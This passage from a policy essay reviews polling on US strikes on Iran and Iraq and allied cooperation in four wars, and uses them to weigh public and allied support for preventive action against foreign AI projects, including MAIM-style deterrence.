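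Actual attacks were less popular. After the American bombing in June 2025, CNN found 56 per cent opposed, with 82 per cent of Republicans approving and 88 per cent of Democrats disapproving. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the opening weekend of the 2026 war, and PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reported a Marist poll from a few days later. Shepard and Daniller's *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) presented Pew's survey of 3,524 adults, and Good Morning America's *Most Americans oppose military action in Iran, give Trump negative ratings* (2026) reported other late-March results.

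| Pollster and date | Question | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, June 2025 | Approval of the air strikes | 44 | 56 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 1 March 2026 | Approval of the strikes | 27 | 43 |
| Marist, early March 2026 | Support for military action | 44 | 56 |
| Pew, 16–22 March 2026 | Whether using force was the right decision | 38 | 59 |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | Support for military action, among registered voters | 39 | 54 |
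| Reuters/Ipsos, 20–23 March 2026 | Approval of the strikes | 35 | 61 |

The first two polls of the 2026 war differ partly because Reuters/Ipsos recorded 29 per cent of respondents as unsure, whereas Marist's two figures cover all respondents. Among Reuters/Ipsos respondents who gave a definite answer, about 39 per cent approved, which is closer to Marist's result.

Party affiliation affected responses far more than question wording did. In Pew's survey, 71 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners called the attack the right decision, while 88 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners called it wrong. Republican support also varied by age, from 85 per cent among those aged 50 and over to 58 per cent among younger ones. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) pooled polls from 1990 to 2026 and found that people's support for requiring Congress to approve military action also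 depends on whether their own party holds the presidency.

The 2026 war also produced little of the rally in public support that Haworth and colleagues' experiment would predict. *Americans Don't Want Regime Change Wars* (Toufanian, 2026) reports that 34 per cent supported a strike beforehand, in a survey by a progressive polling group, and Marist found support fairly steady from January into March. By contrast, *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) reports that 72 per cent supported the Iraq war as the troops went in in 2003. Bush had spent months making his case, whereas 69 per cent of respondents in a later poll said Trump had not clearly explained his goals (Defense News, *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war*).

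None of this proves that voters rejected the 2026 war because it was preventive. They may have disliked its costs, its unclear purpose or the president who ordered it. Many scholars argue that Americans judge wars mainly by their cost and chances of success. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger 2026) challenges that view with an experiment on whether the people of a country consent to American intervention there. Principles may affect support for war, but there is much less evidence for an effect of imminence than for effects of cost or party.

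### Allies in four wars

Allied governments gave the United States far more help in 1991 than in the three later wars:

| War | American justification | What allied governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, Iraq | Freeing Kuwait, with Security Council authority | More than 30 countries joined the coalition, and several others helped to pay |
| 2003, Iraq | Enforcing earlier UN resolutions | Britain, Australia and Poland sent forces, while France and Germany opposed the war |
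| 2025, Iran | Helping Israel to defend itself | The G7 affirmed Israel's right to self-defence, but no European ally joined the bombing |
| 2026, Iran | Continuing an existing armed conflict | Australia and Canada gave support, while Spain and at first Britain restricted cooperation |

Allies contributed roughly $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States. This fits the idea that allies support defence more readily than prevention, since the war was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But the war also had UN approval and a limited aim, and any of these three factors could explain the support.

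Just before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a MORI poll found that only 26 per cent of Britons would support joining the war without proof of weapons from the inspectors and a new UN vote. With both, 74 per cent would, even though the war would still have been preventive. Many Britons evidently wanted someone other than Washington to confirm the danger and the UN to approve the war.

Governments can defy their voters for a while. Spain's prime minister, José María Aznar, backed the invasion of Iraq although about nine in ten Spaniards opposed it. Spain sent troops after Baghdad fell, and a new government withdrew them in 2004.

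### Why action against an AI project would need allied consent

Allies can hinder an attack by refusing the use of their territory. When Turkey refused to host American invasion troops in 2003, a division had to sail to Kuwait instead and entered Iraq late. A government can sometimes do without nearby bases, as in 2025, when American bombers flew from Missouri to strike Iran. A campaign against data centres across China would be much harder to run without them. The United States is supposed to consult the Japanese government before launching combat operations from its bases in Japan, and Japanese voters would know that Chinese missiles could reach those bases.

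Slowing a project by cutting off its chips would depend on allies even more. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory. Allied governments might hesitate to help if they thought Washington was preparing a preventive attack, but export limits under a treaty would be easier for them to justify at home.

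Covert sabotage needs permission from fewer people than an open strike. Dutch intelligence reportedly helped to get Stuxnet into Natanz, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* later reported that the Dutch government had not known what the operation was for. An intelligence service can agree to an operation that its parliament and public would have rejected. But allies that discovered this afterwards might share less information, making it harder for a government to tell a dangerous AI project from a harmless one.

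### What the nuclear polls suggest about AI

Pollsters do not appear to have asked the public about attacking or sabotaging a foreign AI project. The closest surveys concern military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about six such uses that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Respondents who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Those who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

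Foreign competition also affects public opinion on AI. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 per cent to 39, but opinion shifted when they were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes strong support for staying ahead of China. Someone who wants to match China's AI weapons or keep a lead may still strongly oppose bombing a Chinese data centre.

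The nuclear surveys give some reason to expect that Americans would also answer differently about AI strikes in principle and in a specific case. Most would probably say that the United States should not attack a foreign laboratory that posed no imminent threat, but they might divide by party over a Chinese project that their president called a threat to survival. Support would probably also depend on how much a strike was expected to achieve. If it would delay an AI project by only six months, voters who wanted a permanent solution might see little point in it. Warnings about superintelligence, which often mention human extinction, could increase support. Horschig's (2021) dissertation, based on experiments in Israel and the United States, suggests that reminders of death make people more willing to support extreme measures such as a preemptive nuclear strike.

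These percentages cannot be applied directly to attacks on AI projects. People have known for decades what a nuclear bomb does, while many have no settled idea of superintelligence. Iraq and Iran could not destroy American cities, and even the North Korean scenario involved far less danger than war with China. Voters might accept a cyberattack that killed nobody more readily than any of the strikes in these surveys, or they might think it too weak to justify the risk.

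In the poll before the Iraq war, respondents preferred deterrence to preventive war, which suggests that governments could win more support for MAIM by calling it deterrence. But voters who supported the threat might not support an attack if the threat failed. Officials in Beijing and Washington can read each other's polls, so public opposition to carrying out the threat would make it less credible.
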